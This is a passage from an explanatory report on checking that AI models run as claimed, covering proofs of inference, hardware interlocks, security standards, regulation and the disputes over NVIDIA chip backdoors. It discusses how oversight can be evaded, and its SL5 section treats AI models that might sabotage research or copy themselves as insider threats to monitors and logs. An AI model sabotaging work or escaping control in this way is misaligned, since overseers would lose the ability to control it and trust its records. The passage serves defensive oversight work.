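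Unreported work can also leave traces. Adding a hidden conversation to a batch often changes how the GPU rounds its calculations for the other conversations, so their results no longer match what the reported batch size would produce. But some neighbouring batch sizes give identical results, and software that rounds the same way for every batch size removes this evidence.

### Checking a model whose weights are secret

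All of these methods require the checker to have the weights. The testing laboratory may have them, but a customer of a commercial model will not.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes recomputing sampled blocks of the work inside attested hardware, so that customers can check a model without seeing it. Hashes show that nobody changed the recorded data, and a numerical tolerance allows for rounding differences. Relying on attested hardware puts its maker back into the trusted computing base. *IMMACULATE* (2026) avoids such hardware. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, then asks the provider for a cryptographic proof of how closely the answers fit the advertised model.

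### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The provider publishes a short value, similar to a hash, that commits it to a specific set of weights. It can then prove that those weights give a particular answer to a particular prompt without revealing the weights to the checker.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a provider says that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. Repeating the multiplication takes about n³ steps. A checker can instead pick a random list of n numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² steps, which is about 2,700 times fewer when n = 8,192. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems extend the idea to a whole model, using commitments in place of the matrices so that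 the checker doesn't need them.

Proofs were too slow for practical use until recently. Karvonen and colleagues cited a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which can prove answers from Llama 4 Maverick. That model has about 400 billion parameters and is the largest for which anyone has reported such a proof. Solberg (2026) presented a rival system in *Sable* the same month and compared it with FlashProve.

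| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text in tests | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Time to prove, compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes | 106 to 477 mebibytes |
| What a proof covers by default | One token | The whole answer, including the random choices |
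| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The FlashProve time comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The two times are not directly comparable, because Solberg measured Sable against its own serving software, while FlashProve's baseline was a fast commercial-style set-up with eight GPUs (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*).

Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so an insurer with 10,000 such requests a day could prove them all for about $640 a day. Unlike sampling, this would catch a compiler backdoor that changed even a single answer, because that answer would be impossible to prove. It would not expose a backdoor in the tested weights, since the answer would be exactly what those weights produce. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret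 model, so Sable suits models whose weights are public.

Both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which eliminates rounding differences. But the insurer would have to serve that version, and the laboratory would have to test it. On one standard text, Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model ranked the same token first as the original 86.3 percent of the time. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of their originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Even when the versions are this close, safety results for the original don't automatically carry over.

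Song's system is meant to prove answers from the model as providers run it, with ordinary rounding. To save work, it proves only a random sample of the calculation. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass every time. Lowering this limit to 10 percent would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) likewise proves only some of a model's layers, and reports one run on a model with 70 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the provider's work further. Its method commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the values along a chosen path through the network. An older full proof for the same model took 388 seconds. Sampling brings back the problem of rare tampering, because a fault outside the sample goes unnoticed.

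With a full proof, the regulator has to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof. FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to verify the security of their method, but they only tested the programs that implement it. Sable's checking program takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core. Its code is public, and an auditor has far less to read than with a GPU driver and its firmware.

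### A checking device beside the chip

Recomputation and proofs apply only to reported work, so an administrator could still send the GPU a private request that never enters the log. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a small, open-source "guarantee processor" between each AI chip and the outside world, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure.

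Petrie and Aarne call the device an interlock when all data and instructions must pass through it to reach the accelerator. It could record them, block them or encrypt what leaves, all while treating the accelerator as a black box. It could also repeat a small share of the accelerator's work. A Blackwell GPU has 192 main compute units, so double-checking one of them would take roughly 1/192 of the GPU's computing power.

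An interlock close to the chip monitors more data but has to be faster. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring GPUs and 128 gigabytes over the route to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of the memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11 percent of the GPU's, compared with 0.5 percent for the network route.

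The quickest version to build would replace the server's network card. An outside company could make one without the chip maker's help, and Amazon already uses its own network cards to separate customers. But the card could not capture data that stays inside the server, so if the insurer's model fits on one server, it could record the prompts and answers but none of the traffic between the GPUs. It might be able to read the GPUs' memory directly, although a skilled attacker might feed it false readings. Building the device into new accelerators would be more secure, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that these chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

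The interlock needs to be audited instead of the accelerator, and its small size makes this easier. Inspectors could scan randomly chosen devices and compare them with the published design, or install three devices from different makers and act on the majority's result. The enclosure is harder to trust, since Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat the best ones available. Petrie and colleagues add that all parties would need to be satisfied with the security of the supply chain.

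### Network capture and trusted clusters

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers for overseeing projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so oversight doesn't rely on any single device.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The chips' own records of their work | Untrusted suppliers |
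| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Spying and other intelligence work | Hard for third parties to verify |

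The taps copy traffic between the chips, whereas the tap on the insurer's building records only what leaves it. An operator would declare which model, code and data it had used, and inspectors would check the declaration against the captured traffic. They could also rerun parts of the declared work on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides can physically secure. The cluster lets inspectors check secret weights without taking them away.

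The sensors help find work that the operator didn't declare. If the declared jobs account for 6 megawatts and the chips are drawing 10, the operator has to explain the other 4. Power readings can't show what the extra work was, and a small hidden job could fall within the margin of error.

Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. One open problem is how to confirm from captured traffic that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared.

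### What remains in the trusted computing base

Each method supports the insurer's three oversight claims to a different extent.

| Check | Monitoring claim | Logging claim | Weight integrity claim | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Can confirm an AI monitor's past verdicts | Can reveal edited answers, but not missing ones | Yes, except for rare or very small changes | The log, the random choice of entries, the second computer |
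| Zero-knowledge proof | Can prove a monitor's verdict | No | Yes, for every answer proved | The cryptography, the checking program, the commitment to the weights |
| Interlock | Yes, for data that crosses it | Yes, for data that crosses it | Partly, by repeating some of the work | The device, its enclosure, its supply chain |
| Network capture with a trusted cluster | Can show traffic that bypassed the monitor | Can reveal missing entries | Yes, for the parts that inspectors rerun | The taps, the cluster, the absence of untapped connections |

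The monitoring entries for recomputation and proofs are for monitors that are neural networks. The regulator can run the approved monitor on logged texts and check whether it gives the same verdicts, which takes the monitor's accelerator out of the trusted computing base. If the monitor reads activations, the regulator can recompute those too. But recomputation happens afterwards, so if a faulty chip made the monitor miss a dangerous answer, the customer will have read it before the regulator finds out.

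The second computer also has drivers, firmware and compilers, but they matter less than the insurer's because a flaw that affects only one machine will usually show up as a mismatch. A maker that supplied both machines could corrupt them in the same way, so the regulator would do better to use another company's chips or an ordinary processor.

None of this requires the accelerator's source code, but exact recomputation requires precise knowledge of its arithmetic, much of which makers don't publish. *Hawkeye* (2026), another study of how to reproduce GPU results, lists rounding, the handling of very small numbers and the order of addition among the unspecified details. Cankaya had to try every possible 32-bit input to one of the GPU's functions and store the results in a 4-gigabyte table. NVIDIA's closed matrix library also switched between routines in no obvious pattern, so Cankaya had to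 record which routine it used for each matrix size. A maker could spare checkers this work by publishing an exact description of its chips' arithmetic and of how its library selects routines, while keeping the driver and firmware closed.

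## Who must be convinced: companies, regulators and rival states

Repeating a model's calculations or proving its answers costs money, and some other checks need equipment that nobody has built yet. Whether these checks are worthwhile depends on who relies on the claim being checked. An NVIDIA server's attestation that it loaded the approved weights may satisfy an insurer's engineers and the insurer's regulator, but it would mean little to a foreign government that distrusts NVIDIA.

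### AI companies checking their own systems

An AI company that runs its own model already has the weights and the source code of its serving software, and can repeat a calculation on any suitable machine. It mainly worries about accidents, intruders and disloyal employees. It can usually trust the chip maker to be honest, because a maker caught sabotaging a major customer would lose far more than it gained.

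An honest maker can still make mistakes. The compiler fault that degraded Claude in 2025 required no bad faith, and neither did most of the driver flaws that NVIDIA fixes each year. The company should therefore test the compiled model, switch on the hardware's protective settings and keep its logs out of its administrators' reach. It can do all this without the maker's source code, although the code would help it find and repair faults sooner.

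### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, gives AI companies detailed guidance. It defines five levels of security, based on which attackers a system could probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers | What RAND asks of the lower layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the most trivial | Modern devices with a root of trust |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Security updates within 21 days on production systems, including firmware |
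| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Reputable hardware suppliers; frequent comparison of security software with a protected reference copy |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations | Source-code audits of all hardware; confidential computing; logs that hardware protects from editing |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Hardware built in-house or by closely vetted suppliers; formal verification of key components |

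This scheme first requires source-code audits at level 4, so it doesn't require them for a company that fears only criminals and insiders. RAND calls network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap" in meeting the requirement. The level summaries don't name drivers or compilers. Level 4 does require a verifiable record of how all software was built, but RAND warns that such a record doesn't rule out malicious source code.

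RAND's security levels address theft and leave the integrity of models out of scope. Some measures, such as comparing software with a reference copy, help against both theft and tampering. But Level 4's limit on how much data can leave the building in a year would slow down a thief without stopping someone from changing a weight in memory.

The experts RAND consulted also disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures for levels 4 and 5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

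### The draft standard for level 5

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that includes security staff from AI companies, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

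The draft covers integrity as well as theft. It classes AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves elsewhere as insider threats, although it has no measures specifically for them yet. This complicates a company's checks on itself, because if its own models help administer the servers, it has to protect its monitors and logs from those models too.

The draft tells companies buying accelerators to require features in their contracts including a root of trust, attestation, encrypted links between chips, tamper protection, and memory that the chip can block the rest of the server from accessing. The list doesn't include access to the maker's source code. Companies would have to negotiate while the maker is still designing the chip, because the maker can't add most of these features later. Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short, partly because their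 memory isolation depends on the server's main processor.

For network encryption, the draft instead requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, following the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". A backdoor in one device then exposes nothing unless the other device also fails. Buyers can't easily do the same with accelerators because so few companies make them.

Work on less demanding standards is also under way. The Open Compute Project published security requirements for specific types of data-centre device in January 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes draft guidance from NIST, which was open for public comment until 25 September. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for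 AI* identifies gaps in existing standards, including the baseboard management controllers and firmware tools that can let one break-in spread across a whole cluster.

### Customers

The policyholder who asks a chatbot about a burst pipe can't inspect the chip, firmware, driver or compiler behind it, but she can reasonably take them on trust when judging whether the answer is accurate. Nobody at NVIDIA has a reason to interfere with her claim, and if the chatbot misleads her, she still has the written policy and can complain or sue.

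Privacy is harder, because no court can make a leaked conversation secret again. A customer's privacy depends on layers she will never see, so she needs someone else to check them. Apple's public log lets a few researchers do this for every customer.

A business that buys access to a model also worries that the provider might quietly serve a cheaper version. The chip maker gains little from this cheating, so the business can usually rely on the maker's attestation to check the provider. If the weights are public, the business can also recompute some answers. A large customer can also write security settings into its contract, such as error correction and a ban on shared GPUs.

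### Domestic regulators and auditors

A regulator can't assume the operator is honest, because that is what it has to check, but it can often trust the chip maker more. An insurer and NVIDIA, for example, are separate companies with different interests, and NVIDIA would risk its reputation by helping one insurer deceive a regulator. So the regulator can accept NVIDIA's signature as evidence of which firmware the insurer loaded, as long as someone independent controls physical access to the server.

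This reasoning fails if the operator and the maker are the same company. Google designs its TPUs, writes the closed part of their compiler and runs its own models on them. A regulator examining Google's claims about those models would have no separate maker to rely on. It would need to recompute some of the work on another company's chips, or have its own reviewers read the closed code.

A regulator's influence also depends on where the maker is based. A US agency can summon NVIDIA's executives and demand documents, while a regulator in a smaller country may have little influence over a foreign supplier. That regulator may still be able to use the results of an audit done in the maker's country if the two governments are on good terms.

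### What the rules require in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their behaviour. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in many cases until December 2027.

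The Act requires a high-risk system's technical documentation to list the versions of relevant software or firmware and describe the intended hardware, but it doesn't require anyone to inspect that firmware. It doesn't specifically address GPU drivers or compilers. The high-risk rules might not apply to the insurer's chatbot, because the only insurance systems they cover are those that assess risks or set prices for life and health insurance.

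The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack, but the Act doesn't specify how far down the stack that protection must go. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, like the US and Britain, relies on developers to report such figures and has no independent technical way to verify them.

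In the United States, six companies have made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards appear, it is unclear whether the auditors must examine drivers, firmware or compilers. NVIDIA's participation could help because an auditor at NVIDIA could examine closed firmware that the insurer's auditor has no right to see.

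### China's suspicions about NVIDIA's chips

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. NVIDIA had designed the chip for Chinese customers, within US export limits. The regulator noted that US lawmakers wanted advanced chips to have tracking features, and that American experts had reportedly described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

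NVIDIA denied the allegation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, followed with a blog post in August titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a secret control would be a flaw that hackers could exploit, and that building one would damage trust in American technology.

Those are good reasons for NVIDIA not to build a backdoor, but the denial itself is weak evidence. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a probability p that the chip has one. Let a be the chance that NVIDIA would deny it if the backdoor existed, and b the chance that NVIDIA would deny it if there were none. After hearing the denial, the official should believe there is a backdoor with probability

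pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

A company with a secret backdoor would almost certainly deny it, just as an innocent company would. The probability of a denial is close to 1 in both cases, so an official who thought there was a 20 percent chance of a backdoor before the denial should still think it is about 20 percent. A neutral observer can learn little from China's accusation either, because China wants its companies to use Chinese chips and had a reason to raise doubts about NVIDIA's whether or not it believed them.

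Even an honest denial could be wrong or go out of date. NVIDIA's managers might not know about a change an intelligence agency had made at a factory. NVIDIA also holds the key that signs its firmware, so a chip with no remote controls today could gain them in a future update, perhaps because a US law required it. A Chinese owner could refuse all updates, but would then keep every flaw those updates fix.

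In January 2026, China cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy NVIDIA's H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. The H200 is more powerful than the H20 but belongs to the same generation. Reuters described the decision as an attempt to balance China's need for AI chips against the development of its own. That motive is separate from the question of whether NVIDIA's chips contain a backdoor.

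### The US chip-security bills

Congress has moved closer to requiring the kind of tracking feature that worried the Chinese regulator. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the US government a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections of the buyer's premises.

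The definition mentions firmware as a place to put the mechanism but doesn't require the maker to publish that firmware or let outsiders inspect it. An earlier version, in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also listed checks in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and uses the chip's reply time to estimate the greatest possible distance between them.

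The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA privately told him it could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that the company put nothing in writing and didn't respond to journalists who asked it to confirm his account. On 1 December, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that NVIDIA would require certain foreign cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

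The bill isn't law yet. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other export bills. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other concerns chipmaking equipment. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December.

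A publicly announced location check is not a secret backdoor, and a chip can answer a signal without giving anyone control over it. But if the check runs in closed firmware, a Chinese buyer can't confirm that it does nothing else. NVIDIA could reduce buyers' suspicion by publishing the check's firmware with a reproducible build.

The United States wants similar assurance for its own forces. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 aims to stop companies and foreign adversaries from disabling, degrading or modifying military AI systems without authorisation, according to a summary by Eclypsium, which sells hardware checks for this purpose.

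### What a rival state can take on trust

A rival state may worry about the chips it buys, as China did in 2025, or it may have to judge a claim about someone else's chips. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit certain AI models, and an American company used NVIDIA's attestation to show that it was complying. China would then be relying on one American company's word about another, with both subject to the US government.

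China could trust mathematics, equipment its own engineers had built or inspected, and records its own inspectors had collected, but not NVIDIA's signing keys, list of approved firmware or compiler. This favours checks that don't rely on the accelerator, such as recomputation on a jointly secured cluster. Reading NVIDIA's source code would add some assurance, but only if China could also confirm that the firmware and chips in use matched that code.

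Britain spent ten years reviewing source code from Huawei, a Chinese supplier it distrusted, and learned a great deal about the equipment's quality, but the review didn't make it safe to depend on the company. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre near Oxford where security-cleared staff examined its network equipment under the supervision of British officials. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance. Reviewers had found serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and had struggled to confirm that the code they read matched the binaries in use. British officials said they didn't believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. In 2020, after US sanctions restricted Huawei's access to chip technology, the government ordered the removal of its equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

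### How ready the verification tools are

Ansari's April 2026 paper rates 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI, from those already in use to those that exist only as ideas. Six of the 20 are for verification.

| Verification method | Readiness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Treaty among many states |
| Remote attestation | Near-term with commercial chips; needs research to withstand states | Agreement between two states |
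| Attestation of a particular workload | Needs research | Domestic regulation, company self-regulation |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research | Treaty among many states |
| Separate guarantee processor beside the chip | Needs research | Treaty among many states |
| Training runs that start only with several parties' approval | Speculative | Treaty among many states |

The methods that would be most useful between rivals are mostly the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. The ratings are one researcher's assessment of published work, and some of the evidence is already out of date. For example, Ansari writes that confidential computing can't yet cover several GPUs at once, though NVIDIA's newer chips allow this. But the 2026 attacks on Intel's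 and AMD's attestation make the cautious rating for hostile states look justified.

Ansari also argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find. A state could open and alter a few chips in a laboratory, but not thousands. This is persuasive when the suspect is the chip's owner, but it is less help against the maker, because a backdoor in the original design leaves no sign of tampering. Ansari recognises that a compromise during design or manufacture is the more serious threat from states, since it could affect every chip in a production run.

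A second paper, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), applies the same method to 20 ways of overseeing models while people use them. None of the 20 is adequate against a state-level operator. The paper rates 15 as relying on technology that major providers already run, which looks more encouraging, but the rating means only that the underlying technology exists. Another rater independently scored seven of the methods and agreed on five. The other two were verification methods, which that rater considered one step less ready.

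### Arguments over mandatory disclosure

Governments could require chip makers to disclose their firmware, drivers and compilers, either to the public or to approved reviewers. The first argument for this is that most customers lack the bargaining power to persuade a dominant supplier to open its code, and the largest can do so only by negotiating years before a chip goes on sale. Under a law, every buyer would get the same access, and makers would know in advance what to prepare. Disclosure would also let outsiders check the code instead of relying on the maker's denials.

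Chipmakers object that their code contains valuable trade secrets. NVIDIA's compiler and mathematics libraries are a large part of why customers prefer its chips, and a competitor could learn from them even if the law forbade copying. Review under a confidentiality agreement largely answers this objection for a domestic regulator. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, letting authorities demand a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other evidence has proved insufficient, and requiring them to keep it confidential. This power is of limited use for the accelerator stack because the company being regulated may not have the code. An insurer, for example, could hand over its own code but has never had NVIDIA's.

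A confidential review doesn't help a rival state unless that state's own experts take part. The maker's government might refuse to let them, fearing they would look for flaws to exploit.

Publication could help other attackers too. AI models can already find flaws in binaries, so secrecy protects less than it used to, but the transition would still be risky. If NVIDIA published all its firmware tomorrow, attackers could search it immediately, while server owners might take months to install fixes. Makers could reduce this risk by giving reviewers the code first and publishing it after fixing the flaws the reviewers find.

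The objection about cost and delay is harder to answer. GPU software needs frequent security fixes, and if reviewers had to approve each version before customers could install it, servers would stay vulnerable during each review. A law could let makers release urgent fixes immediately and require the review afterwards. But a dishonest maker could label a harmful change as an urgent fix, and the regulator would learn about it only after it was running on customers' machines.
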